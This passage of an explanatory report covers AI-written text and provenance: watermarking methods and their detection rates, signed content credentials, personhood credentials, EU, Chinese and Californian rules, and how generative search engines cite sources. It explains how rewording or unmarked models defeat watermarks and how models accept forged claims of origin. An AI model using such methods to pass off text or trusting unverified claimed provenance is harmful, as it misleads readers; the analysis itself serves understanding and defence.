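ICLR allowed authors and reviewers to use language models, but required them to disclose it and held them responsible for the output. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, the organisers warned that they could reject a reviewer's own papers if a review contained false claims, invented references or signs of careless AI use. Authors could report bad reviews confidentially. The threat again gives reviewers something to lose by being careless, because the organisers know their names even when the authors don't. But someone has to notice the carelessness, and a bland review with no false claims could easily go unpunished.

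Conferences and websites that host papers could also limit how many papers each person may submit. When a paper took months to write, that work limited submissions. A cap would replace that limit with an artificial one, much as Freelancer.com allows free members only six bids a month. Under a cap of two papers a month, a researcher with five thin papers would have to choose two, but a researcher with only one could submit it as easily as before. The cap could also be harder on a productive researcher who works alone than on a large laboratory whose members can take turns submitting.

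### What institutions can use instead

Employers who learn less from letters can look at what applicants have done before. Cui and colleagues found that on Freelancer.com, the correlation between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply rose by 22% after the AI tool's launch. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the advantage of a reputation one standard deviation higher rose from $27.96 to $46.24. A record of finished jobs is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have one, and more than eight in ten of the workers who applied after ChatGPT's release had not yet won a job on the site. Skilled beginners used to be able to make their case in the letter. Reputation is also a poor guide to ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate that it and the other visible characteristics in their model explain only about 3% of the differences in ability between workers.

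Qualifications and track records may lose some of their value too. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied 49,610 freelancers on another website, Upwork, up to March 2026. In the work most exposed to AI, the education, experience, reputation and other qualities shown in a worker's profile became about 7.8% less important for predicting demand, compared with work that wasn't exposed. Price became about 1.1% more important. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that AI makes different workers' output more alike, so clients see less reason to pay for a better-qualified person. If so, qualifications may still show who is more able, but workers gain less from being more able.

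Knowledge at Wharton argues that a recommendation letter from a known referee will still carry weight even when AI helps write it, because the referee is risking her reputation. A professor who recommends a weak student may find that employers ignore her next recommendation. Relying on such letters favours applicants who know somebody the employer trusts, and an equally able person from a little-known college may not know anyone like that.

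Interviews let an employer ask questions that an applicant hasn't prepared for, but they take time. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says that employers on Freelancer.com receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. Interviewing every applicant for 20 minutes would take 20 hours, for a job that typically pays about $100. Most employers would have to choose whom to interview, perhaps using the same letters they no longer trust. Interviews also favour confident speakers, so an applicant who writes well in a second language but speaks it hesitantly may do worse.

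Universities and employers can also supervise people while they write. The Dutch researchers supervised the students who weren't allowed to use ChatGPT, and 18% of them still tried to open it. Supervision gives strong evidence of who chose the words, but an hour of supervised writing is a poor test of work that normally takes weeks. Supervision also disadvantages slow writers and people who can't easily travel, and it may test the wrong skill if the job allows AI.

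Draft histories, which helped clear the winners of the Commonwealth and Caine prizes, let people work at their own pace. They can also show effort, which is still informative. On Freelancer.com, the time a worker spent on an application predicted a five-star result almost as well in 2024 as it had before ChatGPT, although the proposal itself no longer predicted one. Employers can't see that time, and if the website showed it to them, applicants could leave the page open while they did something else. A cheat can also invent drafts unless trustworthy software records the writing as it happens, and some honest writers have no drafts to show.

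## Can authorship be recorded instead of guessed?

Software can record where a text came from while somebody is writing it, so that readers wouldn't have to guess later. AI companies can hide a mark in the text their models produce, publishers can attach a signed record to a file, and writers can collect evidence that they wrote the text themselves. All of these methods are in use, and since August 2026 European law has required AI companies to mark generated text.

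### How a watermark works

A **watermark** is a hidden statistical pattern in AI-written text that lets software recognise the text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often has several good options. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally the model uses a random number to choose. A watermark influences these choices in a way that somebody with a secret key can check.

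Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple way to do this. For each new token, the software goes through four steps:

1. It uses the key to turn the previous token into a number that looks random.
2. It uses that number to split the model's vocabulary, typically at least 50,000 tokens, into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. It slightly raises the model's scores for all the green tokens.
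4. The model chooses a token, and the software makes a new split for the next one.

The bonus matters only when several tokens are about equally good. After "Barack", the model will almost always write "Obama", even if "Obama" is on the red list.

Anyone with the key can later recreate the lists and count the green tokens, without needing the model itself. A person who doesn't know the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The test is

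*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

where *G* is the number of green tokens, *T* is the total number and *γ* is the green list's share of the vocabulary. The result, *z*, is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. If half the vocabulary is green, a passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If it contains 140, *z* is 40/√50, or about 5.7, and the odds against this happening by chance are more than 100 million to one.

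Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested treating a text as watermarked if *z* is above 4, which should happen by chance in about three of every 100,000 texts without a watermark. At that threshold, their detector caught 98.4% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens. Most of the passages it missed were predictable text, such as passages the model had memorised from human writers.

The false-positive rate may be higher in practice. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that keeps repeating the name will contain many green tokens. Counting each pair of words only once helps. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports that the *z* test gives more false positives than the formula predicts, so a company should measure the rate on human-written text before anyone relies on the test.

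Replacing a token can also disrupt the pattern in the next one, because each token determines the lists for the token after it. Suppose somebody who doesn't know the lists replaces a quarter of the tokens in the 200-token passage at random. A token still carries the pattern only if both it and the one before it are original, which is true of about 56% of them (0.75²). The surplus of green tokens falls from 40 to 22.5, and *z* falls from 5.7 to 3.2, below the threshold. In a 1,000-token passage with the same share of green tokens, *z* would fall from 12.6 to 7.1, still above the threshold.

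### Google's method

Most companies that have explained their watermarks use or build on SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. The model draws several candidate tokens with its usual probabilities, then picks one through a tournament. Scores computed from the key and a few preceding words decide each match. Somebody with the key can recompute the scores and check whether the words in a text score higher than they would by chance. The method doesn't favour one part of the vocabulary, so over many sentences "overcast" and "grey" should still come up about as often as they would without the watermark.

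Using several preceding tokens makes the pattern more fragile. If each token's score depends on four earlier tokens, replacing a quarter of the tokens leaves the pattern in only 24% of them (0.75⁵), because all five tokens must be unchanged.

Some writers object to watermarks on principle, as in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). Other critics argue that any influence on a model's choice of words must make its prose worse. The evidence so far is against that claim. According to Anthropic, Google gave watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini models and found no statistically significant difference in how often people rated answers good or bad. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's rules on marking, thinks quality suffers only in very short texts.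 However, user ratings of practical answers, such as recipes, are a crude test of how a watermark affects a short story.

### Who uses watermarks now

AI companies were slow to adopt watermarks for text. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Google had one and found none at Anthropic. OpenAI had developed one but hadn't released it, partly because it feared it would stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. Another possible reason, according to Search Engine Journal, is that almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use it less if it added watermarks.

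The EU's rules changed this. Anthropic now watermarks text from all its current models and several older ones, wherever people use them. OpenAI's approach is narrower (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). In October 2026 it announced that it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for users in the EU. Elsewhere, only business customers who build on its models can turn the watermark on. A press release written with ChatGPT in New York may therefore have no watermark, even if most of its readers are in Berlin.

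Google staff have been unsure which text SynthID marks. In a 2026 thread on the company's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a game developer asked whether text generated through Google's interface for software developers had a watermark. A Google employee first said it didn't, then checked with the team and corrected the answer. The developer couldn't have tested the text independently, because Google has no public tool for detecting its text watermark.

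### What a watermark test shows

OpenAI has published some test results for its watermark, textGrain. According to Rijo, the company set its detector to give false positives 1% of the time. On text about psychology, the detector found the mark in about 80% of passages of 200 tokens (about 150 words) and 95% of passages of 400 tokens. It did much worse on mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words. After a quarter of the words had changed, it found the mark only 17% of the time.

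Suppose a fact-checker thinks there is an even chance that a passage came from an OpenAI model with the watermark turned on. The table shows how likely she should think this is after running the detector, if these rates apply to her passage.

| Passage | Chance it came from the watermarked model if the detector finds a mark | Chance if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 99% | 17% |
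| 400 tokens, unedited | 99% | 5% |
| A quarter of the words changed | 94% | 46% |

Finding a watermark is strong evidence that a passage came from a model that uses it, whether or not somebody has reworded the passage. Finding no watermark is useful evidence against this if the text is long and unedited, but very weak evidence if somebody has reworded it. It also doesn't rule out other AI sources, such as another company's model or one that people run on their own computers, where they can turn the watermark off. Somebody who wants to pass off AI text as their own has an obvious reason to choose such a model.

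A watermark doesn't show that a model supplied the ideas. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If a woman writes a letter in Portuguese and asks Claude to translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries the watermark even though the ideas are hers. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers' own drafts could carry an AI signature if they use Claude to tidy up or translate them. This is much more likely with translation than with proofreading, because a proofread text usually contains too few of Claude's choices for the watermark to be detectable.

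People can also edit a watermarked text afterwards. If someone replaces one figure in a report with a false one, the watermark will probably survive, even though the model didn't write that figure. For reasons like these, United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* argues that Anthropic's watermark is a narrower advance than much of the coverage suggested.

Most readers can't run these tests because Anthropic and OpenAI let only approved organisations use their detectors. Each detector also works only on its own company's mark, so a reader who wanted to check a web page thoroughly would have to ask every company in turn.

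A company could also store everything its models write, or a digital fingerprint of it, and check later texts against those records. This might work for passages too short for a watermark, but the company would have to keep text that users may regard as private. The EU's rules allow this method only alongside a watermark.

### Signed records

A **content credential** is a cryptographically signed record, attached to a file, of who or what made the file and how it was changed. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include technology and media companies.

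Suppose a newspaper publishes a report as a PDF. The newspaper's software first writes a manifest, a list of statements about the file, such as that the newspaper created it on 3 May and used an AI tool to translate two quotations. The software then computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if even a comma changed. It adds the hash to the manifest, which it signs with a private key that only the newspaper holds. When a reader opens the PDF, her software computes the hash again and uses the newspaper's public key to check the signature. If somebody has changed a number in the report, the new hash won't match the one in the manifest.

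A signature is useful only if the reader knows whose key it is, because a fraudster can create a key and attach the newspaper's name to it. So the signer also supplies a certificate, in which another organisation, called a certificate authority, confirms who holds the key. The reader's software accepts the certificate if the authority is on its list of trusted authorities. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls this arrangement a trust model. The reader therefore depends on the authority to check identities properly and on the newspaper to keep its key safe.

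The signer is often a company or a piece of software, not the author. Anthropic's credentials, for example, record that Claude made or processed a file, but don't identify the user.

A valid credential shows that the holder of the key signed these statements and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the statements are true. If the *Argonaut*, the outlet with invented reporters, had obtained a certificate, it could have signed all its articles. The recorded history may also be incomplete. If a reporter pastes a chatbot's text into an ordinary word processor, the software may correctly record that she created the file that afternoon but not where the words came from.

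If the check fails, the file or its record has changed since the signing, or the reader's software doesn't trust the certificate. Somebody may have tampered with the file, or a website may have altered it automatically. If there is no credential, the publisher may never have made one. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* points out that people can also lose one by converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot.

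A credential can include a time-stamp from an independent service, which C2PA's guidance for developers describes as "proof of existence". This could help a writer who later faces an accusation, because even if she could make up old drafts, she couldn't easily fake another organisation's dated signature. The time-stamp shows only that a draft existed by that date, so it is most persuasive if she has a series of drafts that show the story taking shape.

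### Why plain text is harder

People usually copy words without copying the file they came in. If a reader pastes two paragraphs from a signed PDF into an email, the credential stays in the PDF.

C2PA's standard now offers three ways to attach a record to text, according to the documentation for *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Web pages can include the record in their code or link to it. Computer code and similar files can carry it in a comment. For plain text, such as a social media post, software can write the record in invisible characters.

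The invisible characters come from Unicode, the standard for representing the world's writing systems on computers. Unicode has 256 "variation selectors", which software normally uses to choose which form of a character to display. A byte, the basic unit of computer data, also has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one of them. A 5,000-byte record becomes 5,000 invisible characters, several times the number of visible characters in a 150-word post. Copying the whole post should copy the record too.

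In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) point out that this breaks the standard's rules on how to use the selectors. They don't expect it to interfere much with searching or displaying text, but they question whether plain text should carry such records at all. A website can also strip out the characters when somebody pastes the text. Because the hash covers the whole text, quoting one paragraph or correcting a typo breaks the match. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a program that implements the method, the specification reserves it for cases where nothing else is feasible.

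Publishers can instead keep the record in an online repository, where software can look it up. That could work well for official statements, whose wording shouldn't change. But a reader who wants to know whether a ministry issued a statement can often just check the ministry's website.

### Evidence that a person did the writing

A watermark or a credential from an AI company cannot show that a person wrote something, so writers who want to show this have to produce their own evidence.

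Writers can use software that records them as they write. Grammarly, a company that makes writing tools, offers one that separates text the writer typed from text she pasted in or generated with AI. A record of many hours of typing, deleting and rearranging is good evidence that she worked on the text. It is weaker evidence that she composed it, since she could copy a chatbot's answer from another screen, and software can imitate typing. A large block of pasted text doesn't prove cheating, because she may have moved it from her own notes. A missing record means very little, since some people write by hand, and Jamir Nazir often dictated into his phone when writing his prize-winning story.

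These records can also be intrusive, because they may show when a writer was awake and every sentence she deleted. A student who refuses to hand over such a record may look guilty, even if she only wants to keep her first attempts private.

Certificates of human authorship require less. The Authors Guild, an American organisation for writers, introduced a "Human Authored" logo in 2025. An author registers a book, declares that a person wrote it, and may then display the logo. She can still use software to check spelling and grammar. The Guild relies mainly on her word, so the certificate is testimony about how she wrote the book, though she has something to lose if it proves false. A book without the logo may also have been written by a person who never applied for it.

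A personhood credential lets somebody prove that she is a real person without revealing which one. A government or company first checks that she exists and doesn't already have a credential, perhaps by looking at her passport. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises instead. When a website requires proof, her phone performs a calculation showing that it holds a valid credential, but not whose. A well-designed system gives each website a different identifier for her. A forum can then recognise her when she returns, and ban her if necessary, but can't match her account with her accounts elsewhere.

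These credentials would have made it harder for the Zurich researchers to post as invented people on r/changemyview, since every account would have needed a real person behind it. But those people could still have posted a model's comments. The credential shows that a person controls an account, not that she writes its comments, and she might sell or lend the credential.

The privacy risks depend heavily on the organisation that issues the credential. It has to keep a record of whom it has already checked, and if it leaks someone's eye scan, that person can't replace it. A badly designed system could also let the issuer work out which websites people visit. If only a few organisations issued credentials and most websites required one, those organisations could shut people out of public discussion. Refugees without passports and people who reasonably fear their governments would be among the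 first to lose access.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act covers text in two parts of Article 50. Article 50(2) requires companies that provide generative AI to ensure that their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". It exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user gave them.

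Under Article 50(4), organisations that publish AI text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must tell readers that AI produced it. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* explains the main exception, which is that a publisher needs no label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone has taken editorial responsibility for it.

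According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, checking the grammar doesn't count as the required review, and a publisher should be able to show that somebody exercised editorial judgement. The health minister's statement on Sunday clinics would probably qualify if the press officer had checked its content, because she had agreed to answer for it. The writing assistant's output would still need its machine-readable mark, but the ministry wouldn't have to tell readers that a model wrote most of the words.

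The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, explains how companies can comply. It is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are good enough. By the end of July about 190 organisations had signed. Signatories to its rules for AI providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

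The Code generally calls for both signed metadata and a watermark on images, audio and formatted documents. For plain text, a watermark alone is enough, and text under 200 tokens needs no mark. At about that length, OpenAI's detector still missed one passage in five. According to Constable and Hadley, Microsoft had planned to argue that the rules shouldn't cover plain text.

Under the Code, companies should offer free detectors to anyone who may come across their systems' output. But they may limit text detectors to experts, such as journalists and regulators, until the technology improves, because unreliable results could mislead people. This restriction is sensible, but so far it has left ordinary readers with no way to check most AI text, even though the law is meant to help the public recognise it. Fábrega and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, find similar mismatches between what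 policies assume about watermarks and what the technology can do. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI also calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, gave AI systems already on the market an extension, now over, until 2 December to start marking their output. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The next deadline is 2 February 2027. By then, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, companies that follow the Code must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a standard way to query them. A fact-checker might then no longer have to ask each company separately.

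China began earlier and goes further with visible labels. Its rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and require chatbots and writing tools to put a notice on the text they generate and a record in the metadata of any file. People who post AI text must declare it. Social media platforms must look for the metadata and label posts that are, or may be, AI-generated. A user can ask a company for text without the visible notice, but the company must then keep, for at least six months, a log of who received it. This makes AI text easier to trace but considerably reduces privacy.

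California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and supply a free detection tool. The act doesn't cover text. In 2025, lawmakers moved its start date to 2 August 2026.

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers text? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden mark | Watermark for text above 200 tokens, under the Code | Metadata in files | Images, video and audio only |
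| Visible label | Public-interest text, unless someone takes editorial responsibility | Text from chatbots and writing tools | Optional for users; not for text |

The EU and China differ on what readers need to know. China requires that readers be told when a machine produced the text. The EU makes an exception if an identifiable person or organisation has checked the text and will answer for it. The EU approach works better for text written partly by people and partly by machines, and it spares careful publishers the loss of trust that often follows disclosure. But European readers can't assume that an unlabelled article was written by a human.

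### What a missing record implies

As records become more common, readers may start to draw conclusions when one is missing. Suppose 800 of a country's 1,000 publishers are reliable, and none of the other 200 sign their work. If a tenth of the reliable publishers sign, 720 of the 920 publishers that don't sign (78%) are reliable, so a reader has little reason to mind a missing signature. If nine-tenths of the reliable publishers sign, only 80 of the 280 publishers that don't sign (29%) are reliable, so a reader who knows nothing else about an unsigned text should distrust it.

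Each reliable publisher that starts signing makes the remaining unsigned texts look less reliable, which gives others more reason to sign. Eventually the honest people who don't sign are mostly those who can't, such as witnesses to cartel violence in Mexico. Readers then have more reason to doubt their reports, even though the reports are as accurate as before.

Unreliable publishers can sign too. If half of them sign in the second case, 44% of the publishers that don't sign are reliable, up from 29%, and 88% of those that sign are reliable, down from 100%. Readers then learn less from a signature, but people who can't sign also suffer less.

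How much a missing signature matters also depends on who supposedly wrote the text. Suppose a reader thinks, before checking for a signature, that a statement is 90% likely to be genuine, and a forger couldn't sign it. If the statement is attributed to a ministry that signs 99% of its statements, the lack of a signature should lower her confidence to about 8%. If it is attributed to a blogger who signs one post in a hundred, her confidence should stay at about 90%. Applying the ministry's standard to the blogger, or to anything written before signatures were available, would be a mistake, and software that shows the same warning on every unsigned page would encourage it.

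People may also make the opposite mistake and take a missing watermark as a sign that a person wrote the text. This inference will become somewhat more reliable for undisguised text as AI companies mark more of their output. It will remain least reliable for deliberate deception, because a careful forger will use an unmarked model or reword the text.

A newspaper can sign on behalf of a source who can't safely sign her own name. In 2001, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman described another option, the ring signature, which shows that one member of a group signed a message but not which one. A nurse could use it to prove that someone on her hospital's staff signed a warning about unsafe wards, provided her colleagues had public keys she could include. The signature would hide her only among those colleagues, and it wouldn't disguise her writing style.

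## What do AI systems do now with the origin of the sources they cite?

Watermarks and signed records can help only if they reach the reader, and many people now learn what a web page says without opening it. A **generative search engine** is an AI system that answers a question in its own words and cites web pages as support. Examples include ChatGPT with web search, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its ordinary search results). Information about who wrote a page can get lost at every step between the page and the answer.

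### From a web page to an answer

Suppose a resident asks one of these engines whether the council is closing the town's swimming pool. The software turns her question into one or more searches, fetches some pages, and puts passages from them into a language model's input along with the question. The model writes an answer with links to some of the pages. Such systems generally work this way, though companies don't publish the details.

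| Step | How information about origin can get lost |
|---|---|
| Search | The software looks for text that matches the question, so ten rewrites of one report can look like ten reports. |
| Selection | It takes passages from each page and may leave behind the byline, a note about AI use or a signed record. |
| Summary | The model rewrites the passages, which removes any watermark. "A neighbour told me the pool is closing" may become "The pool is closing". |
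| Citation | A link may lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence, or to a copy of the original. |
| Reading | The reader may see only the website's name. |

A reader could recover some of this information from the links, but Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click on them.

Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman, Liu and colleagues asked Google who had won (*How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, 2026). The AI Overview named Paul and cited several sources, but the only one that named him as the winner was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. Anyone who saw the account's name and its other posts would probably have got the joke. The AI Overview presented the joke as fact, and the other links made the claim look well supported.

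### Wrong and missing attributions

The largest test of how AI systems attribute news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and rated about 3,000 answers without knowing which system had produced them. A summary of the same title by the German broadcaster DW reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. 31% had serious sourcing problems, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major factual errors. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

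These results are more than a year old, and the systems were already improving. According to DW (2025), more than half of the answers in a BBC study eight months earlier had significant problems. The EBU was still citing its 2025 figures in July 2026, when one of its managers complained that AI companies make "bylines and editorial principles invisible to audiences", according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

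*Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of AI Overviews in which one claim in nine had no support in the source cited for it. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that about a quarter of the citations in generative search engines didn't support the sentences they accompanied. The two studies tested different systems and counted different things, so they are only weak evidence of progress. An unsupported claim may still be true, but a reader who trusts it because of the link is relying on a source that doesn't support it.

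*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) audited four engines and found that 8.8% of all answers, and more than one in nine of those about health, cited nothing. When an answer does cite a page, the citation doesn't show how much of the answer came from it. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes a study of 11,000 real queries by Huang and colleagues, which found that the summaries drew on Wikipedia more than its share of the citations would suggest, and that those in AI Overviews drew on social media less.

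### Which pages the engines choose

Generative search engines often use different pages from the ones ordinary search returns. Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 and compared AI Overviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Google's ordinary first page of results. On average, only 18% of the pages that appeared in either the Overview or the ordinary results appeared in both. The Overviews were less likely to use popular, government or university websites.

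Part of the reason may be that publishers block AI companies' crawlers. Grossman and colleagues found 21 well-known publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that Gemini never cited, and all of them block the crawler Google uses for Gemini. The block isn't supposed to affect AI Overviews, but they also cited websites with the block less often. Publishers with editors and reputations to protect may be missing from an answer because they objected to how AI companies use their work.

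It is less clear whether the chosen pages are worse. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries in the spring of 2026 and found that the websites cited in Overviews were more credible than those in the ordinary results beside them. Agnoli, Barna and Reilly (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found nearly the opposite for medical questions. The Overviews relied more on commercial health publishers and less on academic and government sources, and the cited pages scored lower on four of six credibility criteria.

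Both findings may be right. Xu and colleagues rated websites on all kinds of trending topics. Agnoli and colleagues rated pages on medicine, where Google designed its ordinary ranking to favour high-quality sources, so an Overview has a harder standard to beat.

### How many cited pages are AI-written?

Allaham and Diakopoulos studied how often generative search engines cite AI-written pages. They used 712 questions from real users: 257 about health, 175 about politics and 280 about the environment. All were in English, and the researchers excluded questions about countries other than the United States. The health and politics questions came from a 2025 collection of conversations with AI search systems, and the environmental ones came from a climate chatbot whose users were mostly in France.

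The researchers entered each question into the public websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which together cited 26,266 different pages. They could extract the text of 19,154 of these pages and ran it through the AI detector Pangram, which labelled 3,056 of them (16%) as likely or highly likely to be AI-written. The researchers left out another 283 pages that Pangram labelled only "possibly AI". They checked 200 of the flagged pages by hand and found that none disclosed any use of AI.

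| Engine | Cited pages flagged as AI-written |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The share was highest for health (16.3%), followed by the environment (13.3%) and politics (11.1%). These topic figures are rough because they count a page once for each engine that cited it and count pages the researchers couldn't read as human-written. ChatGPT's figure also counts unreadable pages as human-written, so its true share is probably higher.

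Most of the AI-written pages came from obscure websites, and only 2.9% came from the 25 websites that the engines cited most often. Pangram flagged 1.3% of the cited Wikipedia pages and 12% of the cited Reddit pages. It flagged all 62 pages from iere.org, an environmental website, and all 28 from factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and admits that it isn't perfect. When an engine cites factually.co, one AI system is relying on another, but the link looks like any other.

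The 16% figure depends on a single detector, Pangram. It made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts and 200 AI-written ones, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had exposed as AI-generated, assuming models wrote all of those articles. Allaham and Diakopoulos therefore treat their result as a lower bound. If Pangram misses the same share of AI-written cited pages and almost never flags human writing, the true figure is about 23% (0.16 / 0.69).

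That share is still below the roughly one-third of English web pages that Visokay and colleagues estimate are AI-written. The engines may avoid some AI-written text because they cite government websites and encyclopedias so often. The audit didn't check whether the flagged pages were accurate, so it can't show how many readers were misled.

Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, asked whether AI Overviews cite AI-written pages more often than comparable human-written ones. They used questions on subjects such as health and money, where a wrong answer can do serious harm. AI Overviews cited AI-written pages more often, even when the comparison was between pages with the same search rank. The difference came mainly from cited pages that were not among the search results the researchers had retrieved.

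This doesn't show that Google's software recognises AI text and prefers it. AI-written pages may answer questions more directly, or Google may draw on a pool of pages that contains more of them. Jonathan Gillham, who co-wrote the study, also founded Originality.ai, a detection company that benefits when people worry about AI text. That is a reason to want the study repeated independently, but not to dismiss it.

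### Do machines prefer machine-written text?

Controlled experiments can separate a preference for AI text from other differences between pages. Many search systems use a dense retriever, a model that turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. According to *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), Dai and colleagues found that these retrievers ranked AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, and called this "source bias".

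*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces retrievers' bias toward AI text to how they are trained. Developers train a retriever on many questions, each paired with a passage marked as relevant and others treated as irrelevant. In common training sets, the relevant passages also tend to be more fluent, so the retriever learns to treat fluency as a sign of relevance. AI text differs from human text in much the same way, so the retriever ranks it higher. The paper describes two changes that reduce the bias, so it isn't inevitable.

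A model may also favour AI text when it chooses between items based on their descriptions. In 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues gave language models pairs of items, such as products or research papers, with one item described by a human and the other by an AI. The models tended to choose the item with the AI-written description.

But this preference may have little effect when a model only has to find an answer in a document. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested this by rewriting or shortening the same documents in different ways, some with a language model. The models seemed to answer better from the AI-written versions, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared versions that had kept the same amount of the information needed for the answer.

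These experiments measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. A search system can rank an AI-written page too high because it is fluent, and the model that reads the page may still evaluate it by its content. But that evaluation wouldn't help much if the search system never passed the model a better human-written page.

### How models weigh a claimed origin

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how far models rely on information in their input. They gave models problems along with suggested answers, many of them wrong. For example, a model might be given the problem 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, along with a calculator result of 137. They varied where the suggestion appeared to come from, running more than ten million trials on twelve models that anyone can download.

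All nine models tested on arithmetic were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came as a tool's output than when it came from a user. They also accepted a user's wrong answer more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" rather than "I believe the answer is", although no calculator was involved in either case. The median difference between the two wordings was 17.6 percentage points.

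Kawada and Kellis distinguish three kinds of provenance in a model's input:

- **Claimed provenance** is what the text says about its own origin, such as "Official statement from the Ministry of Health".
- **Role-based provenance** is the position of a message in the conversation, for instance whether it arrives as a user's message or as a tool's output.
- **Authenticated provenance** is an origin that somebody has established outside the text, for instance by checking a cryptographic code.

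They argue that a model that reads only text cannot tell a true claim of origin from an exact copy of one. Suppose a ministry and a forger are equally likely to have sent a message, and the model must identify the sender. As with AI detectors, the best possible accuracy depends on how much the two senders' messages differ. If the forger can write everything the ministry can, even a more capable model can only guess, because the text contains no evidence of who sent it. Any extra trust the model gives the ministry's messages therefore also goes to the forger's.

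A message authentication code lets software distinguish the real sender from a forger. The real sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message, and software that also has the key checks the code. A forger without the key has almost no chance of producing the right code. The software has to do this check outside the text that the forger controls, because if it only added the word "verified" to the message, the forger could type that too.

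Search engines already record a page's web address, which its author can't change by editing the text. The address shows which website supplied the page, but not who wrote it or whether the website is genuine. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports on tests in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy products from 151 brands. Websites that impersonated real retailers or sold knock-offs appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included such a website, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and only 9% warned against it.

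Kawada and Kellis also found that models most readily accept mistakes they were already likely to make. Gemma-4-31B, for example, accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, compared with 6% for similar wrong answers it seldom gave. This could make AI-written sources especially misleading, because different models often make the same mistakes, and a page written by one model may contain an error that another is likely to accept.

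Asking a model to check a source may not be enough to prevent this. Kawada and Kellis found that on one set of logic problems, models correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to judge it, but then adopted it in 93 to 100% of cases when asked to solve the problem. Similarly, a search engine's model might recognise AI-written text and still ignore this in its answer. But Kawada and Kellis tested fairly small models on problems with exact solutions, not on web pages, and the larger models in commercial search engines may behave differently.

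### When AI text comes round again

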